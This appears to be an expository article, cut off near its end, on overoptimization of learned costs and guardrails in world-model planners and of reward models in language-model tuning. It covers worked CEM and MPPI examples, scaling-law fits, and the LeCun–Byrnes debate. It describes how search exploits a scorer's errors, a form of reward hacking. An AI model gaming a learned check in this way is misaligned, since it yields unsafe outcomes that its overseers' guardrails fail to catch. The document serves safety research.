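# Overoptimization of learned latent costs as planning search budget grows

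## Planning by search in a learned world model

A planning agent chooses its next move by predicting the results of several courses of action and taking the one with the best predicted result. In many robotics and control systems, the predictions come from a world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience. A cost function, which may also be learned, assigns each predicted result a number called its cost, and a search algorithm called a planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost. The cost can include a guardrail term that rises when the model predicts something unsafe, such as contact with a hazard, so that the planner avoids it.

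The planner compares plans by their predicted cost, and these predictions contain errors. Overoptimization occurs when further search keeps lowering the predicted cost while the true outcome gets worse. Researchers have measured it in language models tuned against learned reward models. For a guardrail, the corresponding failure is an undetected violation, in which the agent executes a plan that the model predicted was safe and hits the hazard.

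### From an image to a plan

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, Yann LeCun defines a world model as a causal rule that predicts the state of the world at time $t+1$ from its state at time $t$ and an action. Given such a rule and a target state, an optimization procedure can search for actions that lead to the target. LeCun argues that the rule should not operate on pixels, because much of what happens in a video is unpredictable in detail. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains an encoder that turns each observation into a vector, called a latent, and a predictor that works only on latents. The encoder can discard details that are unpredictable.

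*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) sets out a common way of planning with these two networks. The encoder turns the current camera image $x_t$ into a latent $z_t = E(x_t)$ and turns a picture of the goal into a latent $z_g$. For each candidate action sequence, the predictor computes the next latent from recent latents and actions, then takes its own output as input for the following step, and continues to the end of the sequence. This chain of predictions is a rollout. The cost of the candidate is the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the goal latent:

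$$\hat C(a_{1:H}) = \|\hat z_{H} - z_g\|^2 .$$

*Supervise What Decides Success* points out that this distance alone determines how the candidates rank. Any error in the distance therefore carries over to the ranking.

The agent then acts, observes and plans again, which control engineers call model predictive control. Systems differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. The agent in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) executes only the first action, while the one in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) executes the first $k$. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the agent executes the whole optimized sequence before replanning from the new observation. Frequent replanning limits how far a bad prediction can take the agent off course.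 It suits a goal-reaching task well, since the next plan can make up for a missed target, but it suits a guardrail less well, since replanning after a collision cannot undo the collision.

### How CEM and MPPI search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a Gaussian distribution over action sequences and moves it toward low predicted cost. In iteration $k$ it draws $N$ sequences $a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(N)}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, rolls each one out in the world model and keeps the $M$ cheapest, the elites $\mathcal E_k$. It then refits the Gaussian to them, as in the pseudocode of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025):

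$$\mu_{k+1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\mathcal E_k} a^{(i)}, \qquad \Sigma_{k+1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\mathcal E_k}\big(a^{(i)}-\mu_{k+1}\big)\big(a^{(i)}-\mu_{k+1}\big)^{\!\top}.$$

After $K$ iterations, that pseudocode returns the final mean, which can be a plan that the model has never scored. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) deals with this by adding the current mean to every batch of candidates. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) instead takes the first action of the best sampled sequence.

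Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replaces the cut between elites and the rest with a smooth weighting. Every candidate contributes to the new mean, with a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted cost:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\hat C_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(-\hat C_j/\lambda)}, \qquad \mu_{k+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, a^{(i)} .$$

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how much more weight the planner gives to lower-cost plans. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest-cost candidate, and at a very high $\lambda$ the result is close to an unweighted average of the samples.

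The other settings make up the search budget. A larger $N$ lets each iteration sample rarer plans, good or bad. A larger $K$ lets the distribution move further from its starting point and narrow around the plans the search finds, so plans that were very unlikely at first become typical. A longer horizon $H$ lets the planner account for later hazards, but it also gives the planner more actions to adjust and makes the predictor run for longer on its own output.

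Search budgets in three papers range from 120 to 9,000 rollouts per plan, a 75-fold difference. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) uses 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 iterations, or 9,000 rollouts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* uses 50 samples and 30 iterations, or 1,500 rollouts, with horizons from 5 to 25 steps. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* uses 300 samples, 10 elites and 15 iterations on the robot-manipulation dataset DROID, and a single iteration of 120 samples with a horizon of 8 on the navigation dataset RECON.

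How well the agent does with a given search budget depends on the plan's true cost, which can be measured only by executing the plan. On DROID, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* instead compares the sum of the planned actions with the sum of the recorded actions. This is a reasonable substitute when the robot can't be rerun, but it cannot detect collisions.

### One round of CEM by hand

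Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a chemical spill on the direct route, and its plan consists only of the detour width $a$, in metres. Any detour under 0.8 m takes it through the spill. The task cost is $0.6 + 2a$, because wider detours take longer. The true hazard cost is 6 for detours under 0.4 m, 4 from 0.4 m up to 0.8 m, and 0 at 0.8 m or more. The learned hazard cost is the same except under 0.4 m, where it is 0.5 instead of 6. The planner draws five candidates, scores each by the sum of its task and hazard costs, and keeps two elites.

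| Plan | Detour (m) | Task cost | True hazard cost | Predicted hazard cost | True total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | **1.5** |
| B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | **2.6** |
| D | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| E | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Plan A is the worst of the five but ranks first. The elites are A and C, so the refitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The planner drew the five candidates from a Gaussian with a mean of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.57 m, which has 36% of its probability in the spill. The refitted Gaussian has 69% there. If the planner had ranked by true total, it would have kept C and D, and the refitted Gaussian would have had a mean of 1.2 m, a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and only 2% of its probability in the spill.

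A second iteration makes the problem worse. Five candidates at the same relative positions under the new Gaussian have detours of 0.03, 0.32, 0.60, 0.88 and 1.17 m. The two smallest detours now have the lowest predicted totals, 1.17 and 1.73, and refitting to them gives a mean of 0.18 m and a standard deviation of 0.14 m. Nearly every sample drawn from the refitted Gaussian goes through the spill, and about 94% lie in the range where the learned cost is wrong.

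Researchers often measure how far selection has moved a distribution by its KL divergence from the starting distribution, in nats, and call this the optimization pressure. Here, the pressure is 0.35 nats after one round and 2.0 nats after two.

MPPI does the same thing more gradually. With $\lambda = 1$, plan A receives 64% of the weight and the averaged detour is 0.56 m, which is inside the spill. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A receives almost all the weight and the detour shrinks to 0.20 m. With $\lambda = 5$, A's share drops to 29% and the detour is 0.93 m, which clears the spill. The plan at $\lambda = 5$ is safe only because it stays close to the mean of the starting distribution, which happened to be a safe plan. If the samples had been centred on the direct route, weak search would also have driven the robot into the spill.

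The planted error in the example is large, but choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost also selects for small random errors. Write the predicted cost of plan $i$ as $\hat C_i = C_i + e_i$, the true cost plus an error. Suppose the $N$ candidates have equal true costs and independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner then picks the plan with the most negative error. On average, that plan's predicted cost is too low by about $1.2\sigma$ with 5 candidates, $2.2\sigma$ with 50 and $2.9\sigma$ with 300. So even when the model's predictions are unbiased over all plans, they underestimate the cost of the executed plan on average, and this bias grows with $N$.

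In practice, errors are seldom independent, because similar plans pass through the same network and share its mistakes. This weakens the effect of $N$, since 300 similar plans give fewer than 300 independent chances of an underestimated cost. It also strengthens the effect of $K$, because once CEM finds a plan whose cost is underestimated, it samples the next batch near that plan.

### Three places for the error to enter

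A hazard cost can come out too low because the encoder lost the relevant information, because the predictor foresaw the wrong latent, or because the cost function misjudged a correct one. Let $h(s_t)$ be the true hazard cost of the state the agent reaches at step $t$, $z_t$ the latent that the encoder produces from the real observation there, $\hat z_t$ the latent that the predictor had foreseen, and $g$ the learned hazard cost. Let $\bar h(z)$ be the average true hazard cost over all the states that the encoder maps to the latent $z$, which is the best estimate that any function of the latent could give. The total error then splits exactly:

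$$g(\hat z_t)-h(s_t)=\underbrace{g(\hat z_t)-g(z_t)}_{\text{predictor}}+\underbrace{g(z_t)-\bar h(z_t)}_{\text{cost function}}+\underbrace{\bar h(z_t)-h(s_t)}_{\text{encoder}} .$$

An engineer can measure the predictor term directly by executing the plan, encoding what the camera records, and scoring those latents with the same cost function. Separating the other two terms requires labels of the true state and a way to determine how well the best possible cost function would do on the same latents.

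The encoder's term exists because compression deliberately discards information. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats a world model as lossy compression and places every practical model somewhere between compact abstraction and fine physical detail. It recommends trying to reconstruct the observation to find what the latent has lost. If two scenes differ only in whether a thin cable lies across the floor, and the encoder gives both the same latent, no amount of training will let a guardrail computed from that latent tell them apart.

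A latent can also keep too much information. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* reports that on Push-T, a block-pushing task, planning with a plain JEPA model succeeded in 72.2% of trials when the scene had a single appearance and in 9.1% when it had 24 appearances. A variant called Concat IDM reached 77.2% in the varied scenes. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, the plain model fell from 88.5% to 53.2% and the variant reached 97.3%. These results show that a change in the learned representation can greatly affect a planner that scores plans by latent distance. Because they are success rates for the whole system, they do not show how much of the drop came from the encoder and how much from the predictor.

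The predictor's accuracy depends on its training data as well as on rollout length. The Physical Intelligence Team observes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed body of training data. A predictor trained on a thousand successful grasps and no shattered glass has little basis for predicting that a candidate plan would shatter one, and will likely predict that the grasp continues smoothly.

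The cost function can be wrong even when every latent is correct. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the raw cost is the mean squared difference over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so a hazard that altered the latents of one patch would affect only 1/256 of the terms in the average. The cost in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* depends only on the final predicted step of a plan that covers 25 environment steps, and an episode allows at most two plans. This is sensible for reaching a goal, but the same form of cost used as a guardrail would not account for anything the robot touched along the way.

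### Penalty or constraint

Designers can build a guardrail into a planner in two ways. With $T(a)$ the task cost and $G(a)$ the predicted guardrail cost, a penalty gives the planner the problem

$$\min_a \; T(a) + \beta\, G(a),$$

and a hard constraint gives it

$$\min_a \; T(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(a) \le \delta .$$

A penalty lets the planner trade safety for task performance. If the weight $\beta$ in the spill example were 0.1 instead of 1, plan B would have a total of 2.2 and beat the safe plan C, at 2.6, even though the model correctly predicts that B goes through the spill. A constraint prevents this trade. A sampling planner can enforce it by discarding every candidate over the limit, but it needs a fallback, such as braking, for when no candidate survives.

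Neither the penalty nor the constraint corrects a wrong prediction. With the limit $\delta$ at 1, the constraint removes plan B but admits plan A, whose predicted hazard cost is 0.5. A now leads C by 1.6 instead of 1.1, because the constrained objective no longer subtracts that cost. Raising the penalty weight above 3.2 or lowering the limit below 0.5 would exclude A, but only because the model predicted some hazard cost for it. If the model had predicted none, no penalty weight or non-negative limit would have helped.

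### Safe by construction

LeCun has made guardrails of this kind central to his case for planning systems over language models. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, describes a system with a perception module, a world model, a task objective that measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he calls immutable terms that ensure safety. The system acts by finding the action sequence that minimizes these objectives. The guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory, which avoids the final-step problem, and LeCun notes that the scheme is identical to model predictive control. He lists suitable search methods ranging from gradient descent to tree search. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that he assumes every module is differentiable, so a planner can propagate the cost gradient back to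 the actions.

On the basis of this design, LeCun calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the work to turbojet engineering, where anyone can imagine ways for an engine to explode and the skill lies in building one that does not. The most forceful version is in a post attributed to him, which a personal blog reproduces under the heading *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). The post is a reply to Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, who had argued at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. It states that a system should, by construction, fulfil the goal people give it and "*must* abide by the safety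 guardrail constraints".

The slides and the post differ slightly. A system that minimizes a sum of objectives can trade one against another, so its guardrails act as penalties, whereas "must abide" describes a constraint. If LeCun means a constraint, his claim holds for predicted costs, because a planner that discards every plan over the limit cannot output a plan whose predicted guardrail cost exceeds it. Whether the agent stays safe depends on the three errors above and on how hard the planner searches.

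LeCun's own material offers a partial answer. In his slides, he allows for a world that is not fully predictable, and for planning against the worst of several predicted futures instead of the average. In the conversation with Manyika, he expects future systems to predict how reliable their predictions are. He also proposes in the slides that when a plan does not produce its predicted outcome, the system should adjust the world model or the critic, a module trained to anticipate future cost. That adjustment comes late for a guardrail, since the plan may already have caused the accident the guardrail was meant to prevent.

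The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the claim by criticizing the cost function. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examines the position paper in which LeCun first laid out the architecture. In LeCun's design, a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module, which learning cannot change, computes the agent's discomfort from the present or predicted state of the world. Some of its terms are simple, such as discomfort at a low battery, but LeCun's paper gives no procedure for computing the social ones, such as discomfort at human pain. Byrnes supplies a procedure so that he has a specific proposal to criticize. People review video and audio from the robot's own sensors and rate each frame, from the robot's point of view, on questions such as whether a human nearby is in pain. Engineers then train a network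 to reproduce a weighted average of the ratings and freeze it inside the cost module.

Byrnes then identifies two problems of generalization outside the training distribution. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. He calls both problems adversarial, with the agent itself as the adversary, because a search over many courses of action can find a strange one that gets an anomalously low cost. In the spill example, the frozen network is the learned hazard cost and the strange course of action is plan A. Freezing the network keeps the agent from tampering with it, but also leaves its mistakes in place for the planner to find again. Errors in the predictor add to these two problems.

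One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the cost module would receive latents from the world model, not raw video. Byrnes answered that the scoring network might then generalize somewhat better, but that both problems would remain, and that people would find it harder to label latents they cannot interpret. He also asked how an immutable cost could keep working if the latents change as the encoder learns. The planners described earlier avoid this problem because their encoder and predictor stay fixed during planning, but any agent that kept learning after deployment would face it.

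Another commenter proposed treating immutability as a matter of degree, with the cost module changing slowly and under supervision, and the world model changing slowly enough for people and interpretability tools to keep up. A third suggested learning human reactions by self-supervised prediction of text and video. Byrnes replied that a video predictor offers no way to ask how a person would feel, and that training a classifier on its internal features amounts to the supervised step he had already assumed. In a footnote, he discusses the most obvious technical fix, a penalty on plans that leave the training distribution. He sees some promise in it but worries that it would cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent.

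Bengio's alternative only partly avoids this problem. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes his proposal for a system that understands the world but has no preferences about it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio says that such a predictor could, in the short term, improve the guardrails that companies already place around agents. But an agent that tried many plans against the predictor until one passed would again be selecting for the predictor's mistakes.

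Byrnes argues from thought experiments about very capable agents that can invent technology and reshape their surroundings. A robot arm pushing a block has far fewer strange plans available, and in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* every goal lies 25 steps ahead on a trajectory from the training data. Search in this setting may seldom stray far from the training data, so LeCun's guardrail might work well. It might also fail in small ways, since researchers have already recorded failures of CEM in latent world models. Arguments about the architecture are not enough to determine which happens at a given search budget.

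A larger search could either reduce or increase true violations. Suppose 1% of the plans that a planner samples are both safe and good enough to win. A batch of 50 misses all of them 61% of the time, and a batch of 300 only 5% of the time. Now suppose one sampled plan in a thousand is, like plan A, unsafe but assigned too low a cost by the model. A batch of 50 contains at least one such plan 5% of the time, and a batch of 300 does 26% of the time. Further iterations concentrate the samples on whichever kind the model assigns the lower cost, and a longer horizon changes how many plans of each kind there are. These effects leave open whether true violations fall, level off or rise as $N$, $K$ and $H$ grow.

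## Overoptimization curves for language-model reward models

Researchers have to hold the learned scoring function fixed, vary how strongly it is optimized, and measure true outcomes separately to see how extra search affects those outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this for language models, and later measurements have largely kept its design. Developers tune a language model against a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt to predict how much people would like it. A reward model serves the same purpose as a planner's learned cost, except that higher is better.

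### A gold model in place of people

The true outcome here is human preference, but collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which the optimizer never used.

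They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the initial language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a planner might draw $N$ plans once and execute the one with the lowest cost. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the language model step by step to make responses with high proxy scores more likely. In both cases the language model is the policy, a distribution over responses. The initial policy had already learned from human demonstrations.

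The gold score fluctuates on a single question as the number of sampled responses grows, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 gave a pothole as the answer, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

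### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against the distance between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the initial one,

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})} .$$

They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the average of a score can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ if its distribution under the initial policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. This bound is linear in $d$, which is also a theoretical reason to use $d$ as the axis.

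The gold scores rose and then fell, and a different formula fitted each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have separate values for each method and each proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to a planner's penalty weight. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves away from the initial policy.

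Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so the peak lies at $d^*=\alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs.) For RL, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d=0$, so the peak lies at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and has height $\beta d^*$.

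Gains also disappear faster under the best-of-n formula than under the RL formula. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The RL curve does so at $e\approx2.7$ times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. If both curves peak at a score of 1 at $d=2$, then at $d=4$ best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while RL still scores 0.61.

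The researchers fitted these formulas empirically, and they doubt that the RL formula holds near the origin because its slope is infinite at $d=0$. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats), where its prediction held.

RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so KL is not a common scale for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although RL peaked at a higher gold score.

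### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For best-of-n, the KL follows from $n$ alone. Give each response a rank $u$, the share of the initial policy's responses that score below it. Under the initial policy $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of $n$ independent draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

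With the made-up coefficients $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, where it equals 1.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Drawing 60,000 responses does about as well as drawing four. The curve is very flat near its peak, with the score staying within 0.1 of its maximum from $n=16$ to $n=1{,}000$, so anyone reading the results of a noisy experiment that stopped at 1,000 samples could easily mistake the curve for a plateau. The score would not return to zero until about 24 million samples.

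The formula assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the better one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$. Mroueh extends the bound to more realistic rewards and proves equality when each response has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

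A total predicted cost over continuous actions seldom produces ties, so the formula applies to a planner that uses it to pick the best of $N$ independent plans. A guardrail cost that is exactly zero for most plans produces many ties, so a planner that ranked plans by that cost alone would shift its distribution less than the formula gives.

### What moved the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy's training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size and only $\beta$ changed. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ in both cases. Because the location of the RL peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak much further out. In the earlier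 example with an RL peak of 1 at $d=2$ (4 nats), cutting $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak to $d=3.05$ (9.3 nats) and raises it to 1.22.

More preference data also helped, but the coefficients did not follow a simple scaling law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for having less of it. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. The experiments gave weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

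A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were almost the same.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward during RL to try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on it, as early stopping would have done. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds for planners, penalizing distance from the starting distribution would limit the damage from a bad cost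 function without improving the outcome at any given distance.

### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with both centred on zero. Among responses with proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold score is then

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

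where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score never falls. (Noise with heavier tails can behave differently.)

So the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that it happens mainly because optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could learn to reward length and keep rewarding it far past the point where it helps. The search in the spill example went wrong in the same way.

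Fresh labels can correct such errors, and the RL formula gives an estimate of how much they would help. Suppose developers split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. In practice, the benefit of new labels may not last long. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained only on an expert model's scalar scores. Online updates realigned the proxy, but RL overoptimized it again within 200 steps in every iteration.

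Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges and did not measure how far its scores depart from what people want, so their design leaves out this source of error. They also caution that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

### The same hump without a reward model

Some newer training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC, skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether removing the reward model also removes overoptimization. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty for each method. Instead of a gold score, they used a win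 rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a loose penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so these data support a rise and fall along the $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ axis but don't favour either formula.

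Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a dataset contains only two judgements, that response 1 beats response 2 and the reverse. DPO's training loss is then minimized both by a policy that splits its probability equally between the two responses and by one that always gives a third response, which no one has judged. In their experiments with DPO and SLiC, the trained model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate. A guardrail's accuracy on held-out data may be an equally poor guide to its safety under search.

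### A law that includes the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the missing law for preference data. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $m$ comparisons and a budget of $D$ nats of KL, no policy can gain more than

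$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pm)\}} .$$

The second term comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. The comparisons involve at most $2m$ responses, of which about $2pm$ are relevant, and the data carry no information about any other responses. A policy can at best find the top response among those $2pm$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like $\sqrt{\log(2pm)}$. KL beyond $\log(1+2pm)$ cannot raise this limit. If 1% of responses were relevant, 10,000 comparisons would support a KL budget of 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about $n=545$.

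A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues raised $n$ as high as 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log m}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log m$, 80.3% for $\sqrt m$ and 57.1% for $m$. When they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, $\log m$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log m}$. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log m}$ fitted best in every setting they tested.

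Either way, the returns to data are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log m}$ by only 40%. The experiments tested only one part of the law, how the peak depends on $m$. The formula is an upper bound on what optimization can achieve, so it flattens where a real curve may turn down, and it doesn't estimate how bad the results get past the peak.

Not every curve rises and then falls. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared proxies with two gold models and found that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain from RL did not reflect better true quality, yet the gold score levelled off instead of falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other shapes from theoretical work on inference-time selection: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. It also notes that a proxy that is off by the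 same constant everywhere does no harm, because it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward.

### From responses to plans

The experimental design carries over to planners. A simulator records collisions directly, so researchers don't need a gold model to stand in for the truth, although the simulator may still differ from the real world. A planner that draws one batch of plans and executes the lowest-cost one is doing best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues also repeated their fits with responses weighted exponentially by proxy score, which is how MPPI weights plans, and got nearly the same results. CEM is closer to RL because each iteration starts from the distribution the last one produced. Best-of-n and RL followed different curves, so there is little reason to expect that raising $N$ and raising $K$ will produce the same one.

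Language models and planners differ more in their starting points. A language model's initial policy already gives reasonable answers, so distance from it is also distance from reasonable behaviour. A planner usually starts from a Gaussian over actions, which may be neither safe nor typical of the training data. Some planners do have a reference policy. For example, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) samples plans around a policy cloned from recorded behaviour.

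A planner also searches again at every replanning step, whereas best-of-n selects once per prompt. If each of 20 successive plans had an independent 1% chance of an undetected violation, 18% of episodes would contain at least one. Replanning adds no new labels, so it lacks the $\beta d\log k$ term that retraining adds in the RL formula.

Finally, a gold score has no lower bound, and both fitted formulas fall without limit as $d$ grows. A violation rate stays between 0 and 1, so neither formula can describe it over the whole range. The win rates of Rafailov and colleagues had the same bounds, but the RL formula still fitted them over the distances they measured. An inequality that Mroueh applies to bounded rewards limits the change in any such rate, in either direction, to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The first CEM round in the spill example moved the distribution by 0.35 nats, so the share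 of plans in the spill could have risen by at most 42 percentage points, and it rose by 33. At the second round's 2.0 nats, the limit is 100 points, so the inequality no longer constrains the rate.

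## MPPI planning against rewards learned from human preferences

Bakshi and Bose ran much the same experiment on a planner that Gao and colleagues ran on language models. They trained reward networks on preference labels, ran MPPI against each network at a range of search strengths, and recorded the true return, which is an episode's total reward under the simulator's own reward function. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint from November 2026. They used Anthropic's model Claude for the experiment code, the derivations and the writing, and state that they reviewed all of it. They measured return and task success but not constraint violations, so their results concern learned scores in general and apply to guardrails only by extension.

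### The planner and its scorer

At each control step, the MPPI planner takes a plan for the next $H=20$ steps from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour, makes $N=256$ noisy copies of it and rolls them out. A reward model trained on a labeller's preferences between pairs of recordings predicts each copy's return $\hat J_i$. The planner then averages the copies, with weights proportional to $\exp(\hat J_i/\lambda)$, and executes the first action of the averaged plan.

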